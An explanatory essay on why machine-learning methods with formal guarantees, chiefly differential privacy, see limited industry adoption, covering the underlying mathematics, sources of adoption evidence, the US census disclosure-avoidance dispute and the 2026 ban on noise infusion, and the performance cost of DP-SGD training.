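# Why machine-learning methods with formal guarantees see little use in industry

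## What a formal guarantee promises and how its use can be measured

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers usually judge such a program by running it on examples that were not used in training and counting its mistakes. A few methods also have a formal guarantee, which is a proved mathematical statement that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold.

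Four families of methods offer this kind of guarantee. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, limits how much a published statistic or a trained model can reveal about any one person. Fairness toolkits are software libraries that measure how differently a model treats groups of people, and some of their algorithms keep the difference below a set limit. Neural-network verification proves facts about a network's outputs for whole ranges of inputs. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

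Apple, Google, the U.S. Census Bureau and the Wikimedia Foundation are among the organisations that have used differential privacy, according to Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. The usual complaint that industry hardly uses any of the four families is therefore at least partly wrong for differential privacy. It is harder to judge for the other three, because people mean different things by "use" and the available counts are poor.

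### The common form

All four guarantees share a skeleton: if assumptions A hold, property P holds with bound b.

In differential privacy, P is the property that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output only slightly. The bound b on that change is a number, epsilon (ε), and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The guarantee assumes that the program adds random noise of the right size and that the operator counts every use of the data against the same total. Someone also has to choose the unit of privacy, which defines what "one person's data" covers. The unit may be all of a person's data, a single record or one day of a person's activity, and the same ε protects far less when the unit is one day than when it is all of a person's data.

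A fairness guarantee limits how much some measure can differ between groups. P is that the measure is nearly equal across groups, and b is the largest difference allowed. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) defines the gap simply, as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. A is the assumption that the people the model will be used on resemble the people in the data, and that the data correctly record each person's group.

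In neural-network verification, P is a statement about outputs, for example that an image classifier keeps the same label. The bound b is the size of the input region over which P holds, such as the maximum distance from the original image. A is the assumption that the deployed network is the one that was verified and that its inputs fall inside the region.

For conformal prediction, P is that the prediction set contains the true answer, and b is how often it does, averaged over cases. The user picks this rate in advance, often 90%. A is exchangeability, which means that the calibration data (past cases with known answers) and the new cases could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. Roughly, the new cases must come from the same source as the old ones.

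An important difference between guarantees is whether the operator can make their assumptions true. The conditions for differential privacy concern code and bookkeeping, which the operator controls, and once they hold, the theorem applies to any data. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which depends on how the data arise in the world. A hospital that calibrates a conformal predictor on last year's patients cannot make this year's patients resemble them, and if they differ, it may not notice for some time.

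### A proof and a test

Unlike a test, which covers only the cases someone tried, a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody thought of. For example, if each pixel in a 28-by-28 grey-scale image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, the image has up to 3^784 variants, a number with 375 digits. That is too many to test, but a verification proof can cover them all because it calculates with ranges of pixel values instead of individual images.

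Random testing supports a weaker claim than a formal guarantee does. If 10,000 randomly drawn cases produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, provided later cases come from the same source. This is enough for many products, but it is little help against an attacker, who does not pick images at random and needs only one that fails.

The same difference exists in privacy. In a membership inference attack, an adversary tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A successful attack demonstrates a leak, but Cresswell points out that a failed one does not show that the system is safe, because a stronger attack might still succeed. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented. Adversarial training, a common defence in which engineers train a network on inputs altered to fool it,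 belongs with the tests because it tends to make the network harder to fool but provides no formal guarantee.

A theorem about a network or an algorithm doesn't cover what its assumptions leave out, which can include the data pipeline, the hardware and the rest of the product. A test of the running system exercises all of these at once. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) treats formal verification and testing as separate steps in checking a model before release. It lists simulations, data validation and edge cases under testing, but only one concern, regulatory frameworks, under formal verification. This suggests that published accounts of real projects contained little about proofs.

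### Three levels of use

At the lowest level of use, a library includes the method, and a programmer may have imported that library into a project. At the next level, a team runs the method to measure something, such as the gap in a model's accuracy between men and women, or the share of past cases in which a prediction set contained the true answer. The highest level is a deployed guarantee, meaning a formal guarantee that covers the system people use and whose assumptions hold there. That system must be in production, which Paleyes and colleagues define as the setting where a product or service is available to its intended audience.

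A project can measure a model well and stop there. The American company Upstart uses a machine-learning model to assess loan applicants. Under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the law firm Relman Colfax independently monitored the model. The firm found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables served as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but it did find disparities in approval for Black applicants. In September 2022 it reported on a newer version and identified an alternative that would probably have been viable and less discriminatory. By then Upstart had updated its model again, so the firm recommended the testing methods rather than that alternative.

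Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but it refused a less discriminatory model that the monitor proposed because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, the company offered an alternative, the monitor did not validate the company's claims for it, and the parties reached an impasse. The final report came out in March 2024. Outside experts had measured the gap thoroughly with the company's cooperation, but the live model still had no validated limit on it. Even the monitor's alternative would have reduced the measured gap without proving a limit on it.

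### Where the evidence comes from

Public registries are the most direct source on deployed guarantees, because an entry can name the organisation, the value of ε and the unit of privacy. Differential privacy has such a registry, and according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy goes public*, the organisations in it reported their own deployments. Many organisations have reasons to stay out. Practitioners told Nanayakkara and colleagues that an entry invites criticism, that regulators could use the details against a company, and that publishing would reveal that the company holds sensitive data. One participant knew of large companies that train models with differential privacy and thought they might not be disclosing this because they were unsure how well the protection works. Another expected firms with weak implementations to stay out to avoid looking bad. If they are right, a registry undercounts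 deployments and overstates their quality.

Company statements have the same bias, and they often omit the numbers needed to interpret them. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, separates deployments with a published ε and unit from those where a company only mentions the method. The second group includes Microsoft's Workplace Analytics and two Google Maps features, for which he found no published parameters. Published numbers can mislead too. When Google shared data on people's movements with researchers, the resulting paper gave an ε of 0.66 but did not spell out the unit, which was a single person's trip between two fixed areas in one week. A reader could easily have thought the guarantee covered everything about a person. The research team published a clarification after other researchers objected. In a project to share smart-meter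 data, the technical paper reported an ε of 0.843, but Desfontaines applied the correct formula and got 4.72. The correction raises the limit on how much an output's probability can change from a factor of roughly 2.3 to roughly 112.

Code searches depend less on what companies choose to announce. They can show which projects import a library and, with more labour, what the projects do with it. Most of the raw hits have to be discarded. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) started with 1,885 candidate repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and kept 204, after removing, among others, those where the import was only a comment or where no code ever called the library. Private code is a larger problem for a question about industry. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), 63% of repositories were public, but 81.5%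 of contributions went to private ones. A search of public code therefore covers most of the projects but less than a fifth of the work, and it misses most commercial products. Code that companies keep on their own servers does not appear on GitHub at all.

Download counts mostly overstate use. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the JavaScript package registry counts every time its servers deliver a package file, including to automated build servers, mirrors (servers that keep copies of the whole collection) and robots that download every package for analysis. Most machine-learning libraries are in Python, where download counts have similar problems. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts "highly inaccurate" because scripts inflate them, the installer's cache lowers them, and mirrors can do either. One of its sample queries finds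 26.2 million downloads of a popular testing tool in 30 days, 24.3 million of them through the standard installer, but build servers use that installer as well as people. PyPI Stats, which displays the Python figures, leaves known mirror software out of its cumulative totals. The distortion is probably worst for specialised libraries. A robot that fetches every package once adds almost nothing to a total in the millions, but a few dozen such robots can account for much of the traffic of a library with a handful of users. A download count is therefore weak evidence even that a person has tried a library, and no evidence about its use in products.

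Interviews are the only one of these sources that gives reasons, but their samples are small and seldom random. Nanayakkara and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners recruited through their own professional networks. Fourteen held doctorates, and the median participant rated their own familiarity with differential privacy as high as the scale allowed. Such people can explain what makes a deployment hard, but they are poorly placed to explain why most firms never started one, because the sample leaves out everyone who considered the method and decided against it.

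Most of these sources provide better evidence that a method is used than that it isn't. One well-documented product is enough to show that a method works in production somewhere. Finding no examples is only weak evidence of disuse when the relevant code is private and companies have reasons to stay silent. A claim that industry does not use a method therefore needs evidence from people who could have adopted it and did not.

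### Four possible explanations

Engineers tend to blame lost performance for the low use of these methods. Cresswell notes that many techniques for privacy, fairness and robustness reduce accuracy, and that no amount of protection makes an inaccurate model useful. But he also points out that a model that breaks privacy or discrimination law may never reach the market, however accurate it is. If lost performance is the main obstacle, adoption should be highest where the loss is smallest. For differential privacy, that would be on very large datasets, where the added noise has little effect.

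The methods may also be too difficult to understand or use. Cresswell calls guarantees stated in terms of ε an infamous case of bad communication, because people without technical training cannot tell what a given value means for them. If difficulty is the obstacle, the early adopters should be organisations with specialists on staff, and better tools and plainer explanations should lead the rest to adopt the methods.

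Companies may also have too little incentive to adopt formal guarantees. The company pays for the guarantee, but much of the benefit goes to people who will never know they had it. A participant in the interviews by Nanayakkara and colleagues expected some people inside companies to see even a registry entry as a liability. If incentives are the main obstacle, adoption should depend on laws, contracts and public pressure, and better software should make little difference.

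These three explanations assume that the guarantee is worth having, but it may cover something other than what the user needs. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that IBM advises using its fairness toolkit, one of the best known, only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, which are a small part of what companies build. In conformal prediction, the chosen coverage rate holds over the whole population, so coverage can be lower for a particular group, and a doctor who mainly treats that group can't count on the chosen rate for those patients. When the guarantee doesn't match the user's needs, a method could go unused even if it were cheap, easy and well rewarded.

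Real cases seldom fit a single label. Upstart said it refused the monitor's model because it would lose accuracy, which counts as "cost". But the lender would have borne that loss while rejected applicants stood to gain, and a company with a stronger reason to care about those applicants might have accepted it.

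## Differential privacy for published statistics

Exact statistics can reveal facts about one person even when they contain no names. Suppose a statistics office reports that 5 of the 12 residents of a village receive a disability benefit. A month later one person moves in, and the office reports 6 of 13. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows about the move can work out that the newcomer receives the benefit. Deleting names from the office's records would not prevent this.

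Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding a small random error to each published figure. The office controls the size of the error. Large organisations have used the method in production for years, so there is a record of the guarantee's drawbacks and of who objects to them.

### The definition

Call the program that produces the statistics M, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

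Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so one person's data can neither raise nor lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10.

The same factor limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and thinks a certain neighbour is equally likely to be in the data or not. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99.995% sure at ε = 10, which is almost no limit. Garrido, Liu and colleagues point out in *Lessons Learned* (2023) that the guarantee holds whatever background information the attacker has. Deleting names gives no such protection, and researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in "anonymised" data by matching it with other sources.

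Differential privacy limits only what can be learned about a person because their own data were included. If a survey shows that most miners in a town have lung disease, readers learn something about every miner there, including those who refused to take part. Differential privacy permits this because the survey's results would have been almost the same without any one participant's data.

### Adding the noise

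The standard way to meet the definition for a number such as a count or a total is the Laplace mechanism. The operator first works out the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most it can change when one person's data enter or leave. For a count of people, that is 1. The operator then chooses ε and divides the sensitivity by it to get the noise scale, b. The Laplace distribution with that scale is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero, and its density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The operator draws a random number from this distribution, adds it to the true statistic and publishes the result.

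To prove the guarantee, let f be the true statistic. The density of a published value y is proportional to e^(−|y − f(D)|/b) if the data are D, and to e^(−|y − f(D′)|/b) if they are D′. The distances from y to f(D) and to f(D′) differ by at most the sensitivity, so the ratio of the two densities is at most e^(sensitivity/b). Since b is the sensitivity divided by ε, this bound equals e^ε, as the definition requires. The proof assumes that the noise is an exact real number, which a computer cannot produce, and careless software can lose the guarantee as a result.

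Laplace noise with scale b has a standard deviation of √2 × b, which for a count is about 1.4 people at ε = 1 and 14 people at ε = 0.1. In a city of 200,000, 14 people are 0.007% of the population, and no planner would notice the error. In the village of 12, the same noise makes the figure useless, because the error exceeds 12 people about 30% of the time and the published population is below zero about 15% of the time. At ε = 1, the village's figure is within three people of the truth about 95% of the time, which is good enough for some purposes but not for deciding whether a school has enough pupils to stay open.

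For totals and averages, the operator also has to cap each person's contribution. Without a cap, one very rich person could change a town's total income by any amount, so the total's sensitivity would have no limit and no finite amount of noise would be enough. With a cap of $200,000 and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about $283,000 on the total, or about $28 on the average for 10,000 people. The cap also lowers the average by cutting off the top incomes, and raising the cap to reduce this bias requires more noise.

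All this assumes that the operator holds the true data and can keep them safe, which is called the central model. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the operator never sees a true answer. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, each device would send the true answer 73% of the time and the false one otherwise, and the operator would correct the total for the expected number of false answers. With a million devices, the corrected count is typically off by about 960, compared with 1.4 in the central model. With a thousand devices, it is off by about 30, or 3% of all users. The local model requires less trust in the operator, but it is practical only for organisations with a huge number of users.

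### How losses add up

Each additional statistic about the same people gives an attacker more information. Under the basic rule, sequential composition, the ε values add up, so 100 queries at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 10. Each answer can shift the probabilities by a factor of up to e^0.1, and 100 such factors multiply to e^10.

An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If someone asks for the population of the village 100 times, and each answer carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of 14, the average has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Garrido and colleagues therefore recommend that systems track a privacy budget, which is the total ε that the operator allows across all queries. Once the budget is used up, the system must refuse further queries, even harmless ones.

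Some refinements let an office publish more useful statistics within the same privacy budget. Privacy losses from queries about separate groups of people do not add up, because each person is in only one group, so publishing counts for every county in a country uses no more of the budget than publishing a count for one. Processing the noisy output uses none of the budget, so an office can replace negative populations with zero or adjust the counts of towns to match the total for their county. Operators who accept a very small probability, δ, that the ordinary limit fails can also use tighter methods of adding up the losses. With δ at one in a million, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of about 6.3 instead of 10.

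A census is a hard case for these rules. Suppose an office publishes 20 tables for each of five levels of geography, from the neighbourhood up to the nation, and uses ε = 0.1 for each table. Every resident appears in all 100 tables, so the total ε is 10 under the basic rule, which is already a weak guarantee. Yet the noise in each count still has a standard deviation of 14, which is too much for a neighbourhood of 50 people. The office's options are to publish fewer tables, accept a larger ε or move more of the privacy budget to the tables that matter most.

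### Why nobody can say which ε is right

The theorem holds for every value of ε and gives no basis for choosing one. An organisation wants to limit harm, but the harm associated with a given ε depends on factors outside the theorem, including what an attacker already believes and what membership in the dataset implies. Someone who sees a 1% chance that a neighbour is among a clinic's patients can become at most 2.7% sure at ε = 1, but up to 60% sure at ε = 5. Being known as a patient of an addiction clinic can also harm a person far more than being known as a member of a library.

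ε is also only a ceiling. It allows for the worst possible attacker, who knows everything about everyone else, and real attackers usually learn less. A release with ε = 10 may therefore be quite safe in practice. But if it is, the theorem isn't what shows it, and the operator has to fall back on the kind of testing that differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

People would disagree about what ε should be even if they knew the risks perfectly, because more noise better protects the people in the data but makes the statistics less accurate for those who use them. Mathematicians have no special authority to settle that disagreement. Deployments are also hard to compare, because two with the same ε can protect very different units of privacy. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines for evaluating differential privacy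 guarantees to make the point that the unit of privacy and the choice between the central and local models matter as well as ε.

In practice, people look at what others have done. When Nanayakkara and colleagues asked 16 practitioners to plan a new deployment using a registry, the participants based their choices on similar past deployments but differed on what counted as similar. Following precedent at least produces a norm that outsiders can criticise, but it does little to justify a new choice of ε if the early users chose theirs mainly to keep the data usable.

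### Who uses it

Nanayakkara and colleagues call the adoption of differential privacy over the past decade "substantial". Their prototype registry described 21 deployments, using published papers, blog posts and other public documents. A systematic review by Khavkin and Toch found at least 42. The start-up Oblivious began a public registry in 2024. A version that included much of the Harvard team's work went online in September 2025, with a proposal that NIST host it.

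The Harvard team suggests three levels of detail for registry entries. The lowest requires little more than a name, a description, a year and the organisation responsible. The second also requires ε and the unit of privacy, and the third also requires an account of how privacy losses add up over several queries. This makes it easier for hesitant companies to take part. But an entry at the lowest level doesn't show that a company has deployed a formal guarantee, because without ε and the unit of privacy nobody can tell what the company has promised.

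Most known users of differential privacy have data on very large numbers of people, as one would expect if lost accuracy were the main obstacle. According to Garrido and colleagues, Apple, Google and Microsoft collect information from their users under the local model, which only works at that scale. LinkedIn applied the central model to queries about its members. However, these companies also employ specialists who can build such systems, so the explanation could also be that the method is too difficult for everyone else. A lack of free software cannot be the reason, because Google, IBM, Meta, Harvard and several others had released open-source tools by 2023.

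Differential privacy reaches many people, since a census covers everyone in the country and a feature on a popular phone may cover hundreds of millions of users. But 42 deployments in nearly two decades is tiny compared with the number of organisations that hold personal data. Even if companies had kept nine out of ten deployments secret, the true number would be about 420.

Garrido and colleagues emphasise this second point, writing that, with limited exceptions, differential privacy "has failed to achieve widespread adoption in the enterprise domain". They started from this claim and did not measure it, because they chose nine companies that had not deployed the method. Their study can show what such companies do instead, and what the companies' analysts would want from differential privacy.

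### Inside nine companies that do not

Between November 2021 and August 2022, Garrido and colleagues interviewed 19 data analysts and engineers and five data stewards, who control access to data. They spoke to ten analysts and all five stewards at one corporation. Five of the interviewees' companies operated in the European Union and four in the United States. Most of the interviews with analysts took about an hour.

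Most of the interviewees did not know what differential privacy was, and only two had any familiarity with it, neither at a technical level. The researchers had to explain the idea before they began. Noisy results and awkward software therefore cannot have been the obstacle for most of these people, since they had never tried either. Their superiors or legal departments might have considered the method and rejected it, but the researchers could not learn that from interviews with analysts.

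All nine companies relied on traditional anonymisation. They removed names and e-mail addresses, cut digits off GPS positions, replaced exact ages with ranges, and dropped outliers and columns that an analyst didn't need. Some also barred analysts from opening several datasets at once, so that they couldn't combine them. At one company, analysts could see clients' names, house prices, mortgages and incomes because the clients had consented to that use. None of these measures provably protects privacy, but the companies used them to comply with the law, and as long as regulators accept them, the companies have no legal need for differential privacy.

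The interviews did uncover a problem that differential privacy might solve. Analysts described long bureaucratic procedures for getting access to sensitive data, and each new project could mean another wait. Once they had access, little prevented misuse except policies that the companies scarcely enforced. Garrido and colleagues suggest that analysts could explore data through differentially private queries before getting full access. This would save time, and analysts mostly write SQL database queries of a type that differential privacy handles well. The researchers also list seven gaps in the existing tools and find that no tool is best in every respect.

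They conclude that the remaining gap between theory and practice is mainly an engineering problem, "within striking distance". That seems too optimistic, because better tools would make a trial easier but would not give the stewards a reason to start one. The stewards cared more about security, which means keeping intruders out, than about privacy, which also means limiting what authorised analysts can learn. And an analyst who eventually gets the exact data has little reason to want noisy answers, except while waiting for it.

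The 16 practitioners in the registry study, by contrast, already knew differential privacy well. They hoped that a registry would help them explain it to colleagues such as lawyers, so even where the expertise exists, someone still has to explain the method to the rest of the organisation. They also saw effort and risk in publishing the details of a deployment.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau had an unusually strong reason to adopt differential privacy, because federal law forbids it to publish anything from which a reader could identify a particular person's data. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which means randomly exchanging some details between records. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), Desfontaines writes that the bureau then discovered outsiders could reconstruct individual records from its published tables. By his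 account, it tried several alternatives and chose differential privacy because, of the options that stopped the attack, this one kept the statistics most useful. He adds that the bureau set the privacy parameters with usefulness in mind and did not insist on values that would give a very strong guarantee.

John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, led the change. Officials argued that faster computers, voter registration lists and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The bureau added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations that determine how many seats each state has in Congress.

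After early tests, many data users feared that the new figures would be useless for small areas. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method but later dropped the case, and states across the country drew their districts with the noisy data. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the release of new 2020 results. A three-judge court dismissed the suit on 3 February 2026 because the time limit had passed, according to Loyola Law School's *S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The group filed again, this time against a different statistical technique.

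Desfontaines, who supports differential privacy, concedes the users' point that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010. But swapping had introduced errors into the 2010 figures too, and few users had paid attention to them. Differential privacy made the errors so visible that demographers could no longer treat the data as exact. An agency that proves how much it protects people has to disclose how much noise it adds, and critics can then attack that figure. A cruder method with hidden errors may meet less resistance. Desfontaines also alleges that some users were angry because they had been reconstructing individual records themselves and no longer could.

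### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the method. Its order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids "noise infusion" in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order's preferred way to protect confidentiality is "coarsening", which means publishing less detail by rounding, merging groups or giving ranges. The agencies may withhold figures ("suppression") only as a last resort. The order took effect the same day, and Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the public had no opportunity to comment.

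The ban covers much more than differential privacy. In the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), noise infusion also includes swapping and synthetic data. The bureau has swapped records since the 1990 census and has protected its Quarterly Workforce Indicators with another kind of noise since 2002. None of these older techniques has a guarantee like differential privacy's, so the department was not objecting to formal proofs as such.

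The department says its reason is accuracy. The order makes "accurate and objective information" the primary objective, and the Census Bureau says the 2020 method raised concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and trustworthy. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products. NPR asked her for specific examples and got no answer.

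Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, sees a political motive. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork 2026), which other leading researchers also signed, links the order to the Center for Renewing America, an organisation founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought. That group had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census. Dwork replies that the law requires the bureau to conceal this information. The complaint is good evidence of why one influential group disliked the method, but it does not establish the Commerce Department's motive.

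Her technical objection is stronger. It starts from an example in the Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*. If a county has two breweries and the bureau publishes their combined number of employees, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the competitor employs. Dwork and her co-signers extend this to a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four businesses, the bureau merges categories and publishes one total for each town, one for all brewing and one for all bottling.

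Suppose the published totals are 20 employees in each town, 23 in brewing and 17 in bottling. Many combinations of staff numbers for the four businesses fit these totals. Suppose a total of 25 is also published for the publicly owned businesses, which are the brewery in North Bend and the bottling company in South Bend. Adding the brewing and public totals and subtracting the South Bend total gives 23 + 25 − 20 = 28, which is twice the staff of the North Bend brewery. That brewery therefore has 14 employees, and the other three numbers follow by subtraction. The five totals together disclose the staff of every business, although none of them does so alone.

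Under differential privacy's composition rule, a fifth table raises the total ε by a known amount. Coarsening has no such rule, so the bureau has to search all the tables it publishes for dangerous combinations. Simple rounding has the same weakness. If the newcomer to a village raises a count from 14 to 15, the figure rounded to the nearest ten jumps from 10 to 20, and anyone who knows that only one person has arrived can work out that the true count rose from 14 to 15.

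Rounding can also be less accurate than adding noise. Rounding to the nearest ten produces errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9, twice that of Laplace noise on a single count at ε = 1. The Association of Public Data Users states in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that modern methods often give more accurate data than rounding. The comparison depends on ε and on how many tables share the privacy budget. With 100 tables at ε = 0.1 each, rounding would be much more accurate but would provide no formal privacy guarantee.

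Abowd expects coarsening to do the most damage to the data used for drawing voting districts. He told NPR that it would drastically reduce the data's detail and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. APDU warns especially about rural places, noting that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. The bureau may have to merge such counties or publish nothing for them.

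The data users' warnings are harder to discount than those of Dwork and Abowd, who both have a personal stake in differential privacy. Data users had complained about noise in 2020 and stood to gain most from a ban, yet five of their professional bodies warned in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the order would bring less privacy, less usable data or both. APDU reports that even critics of the 2020 method have deep concerns about the order.

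The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* takes a milder view. It accepts that policy can legitimately set the balance between accuracy and confidentiality, but cautions that a policy can demand more than the methods can deliver. That caution is fair. The department was entitled to accept more risk in exchange for more accuracy, and it could have done so by asking for a larger ε. Instead it prohibited the method, but the order expressly leaves in force the confidentiality law, which still requires strong protection. Without noise, the bureau can meet that requirement only by publishing less detail.

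The order's first visible effect was a delay. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a date for the 2025 one-year estimates of the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households, because it was still looking for methods that complied. In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested to the Commerce Secretary. The estimates came out on 29 October, the first from this survey under the new policy, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026). The main estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 inhabitants, and a supplementary set covers those with at least 20,000. The five-year estimates, which the Census Bureau (2026) now plans to publish in January 2027, will be a harder test because they include much smaller areas.

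As of early December 2026, the order remains in force. It does not affect products the agencies had already published, including the 2020 census. The change to the new methods has not progressed far. The bureau expects to complete it for the American Community Survey by 2029, and some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with the states require it. In August, the bureau's leaders told a meeting of statisticians that they were not discontinuing any products (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*).

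The Census Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census. It has since marked *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* as out of date, and it intends to release a sample of coarsened data for public comment in mid-2027. A new president could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but the bureau would then have little time to rebuild the system it has abandoned.

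## Training models with differential privacy

A trained model can leak personal data just as a published table can. Language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text, sometimes reproduce parts of that text exactly, including names and phone numbers. Differential privacy can limit such leaks. The noise then has to protect everything the model learns, which it stores in millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

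### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the parameters so the model does better on that example. The program averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats with a new batch. Nothing limits how much one unusual example can affect the result.

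DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) adds a limit and some noise. One step works like this:

1. The program draws a random batch of about B examples.
2. It computes the gradient g of each example separately.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length, or norm, of C. This means multiplying g by min(1, C/‖g‖), so that long gradients shrink to length C and short ones stay as they are.
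4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds a random number to every entry of the sum, drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by B and uses it to update the parameters.

Nobody can calculate how much one example would otherwise affect a neural network, so DP-SGD imposes a limit by clipping each example's gradient, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes. After clipping, adding or removing an example changes the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping limit, C, whatever the example contains. The privacy losses of the training steps add up, as they do for repeated queries to a database, and software called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Clipping makes the method slow because it requires a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training software computes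 the average gradient directly.

Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. The noise added in step 5 is the same size whether the batch has a thousand examples or half a million, but the sum it is added to grows with the batch. After the division in step 6, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σC/B. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity, with C set to 1, the noise-batch ratio.

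Google's VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, used a σ of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples. If C is 1, the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and the noise has a typical length of √10⁹ × 0.61/518,000, or about 0.04. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the noise would have a length of about 19, far greater than that of the average gradient. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is one reason why the noise does more harm to large models.

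Large batches also require more computation per step and use each example more often, which uses up the privacy budget faster unless σ rises.

### What δ adds

DP-SGD cannot meet the definition of differential privacy from the previous section exactly. Far from its centre, a Gaussian curve falls so steeply that a small shift changes the density by an enormous factor, so no fixed e^ε can cover every outcome. These outcomes are very rare, and the definition for DP-SGD allows for them by adding δ, the small probability of failure from the previous section:

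Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, say that δ should be negligible. It must be small because a program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the inequality even at ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that program would expose one record on average.

Engineers accept a nonzero δ because it lets them use Gaussian noise, which suits long lists of numbers such as gradients. The amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the gradient's length, which clipping limits to at most C. The amount of Laplace noise would depend on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which can be more than 30,000 times the length for a model with a billion parameters.

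The pair (ε, δ) also limits how well an attacker can tell whether an example was in the training data. If the attacker accepts being wrong about 1% of the examples that were not in the data, the inequalities given by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal imply that, at ε = 2, the attacker can detect at most 7.4% of the examples that were in the data. At ε = 10, this limit rises to more than 99.99%.

### The cost in performance

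To find out how privacy affects performance as models grow, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. The models had 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, and the team trained them without noise and at 18 noise levels. From the results, they estimated the best model a developer could train with a given amount of computing, a given ε and data from a given number of people, if each person contributed one sequence of text.

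They found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. If training uses 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model would have about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. Extra computing also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the limit is around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To get a better model, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker guarantee. To train a billion-parameter model well, they suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations.

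Weakening the guarantee helps less than one might hope. At ε = 1,000, differential privacy provides no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, yet the best ratio of training text to model size was still more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary training. A company that chooses a huge ε to preserve performance could therefore lose much of that performance anyway and get almost no guarantee.

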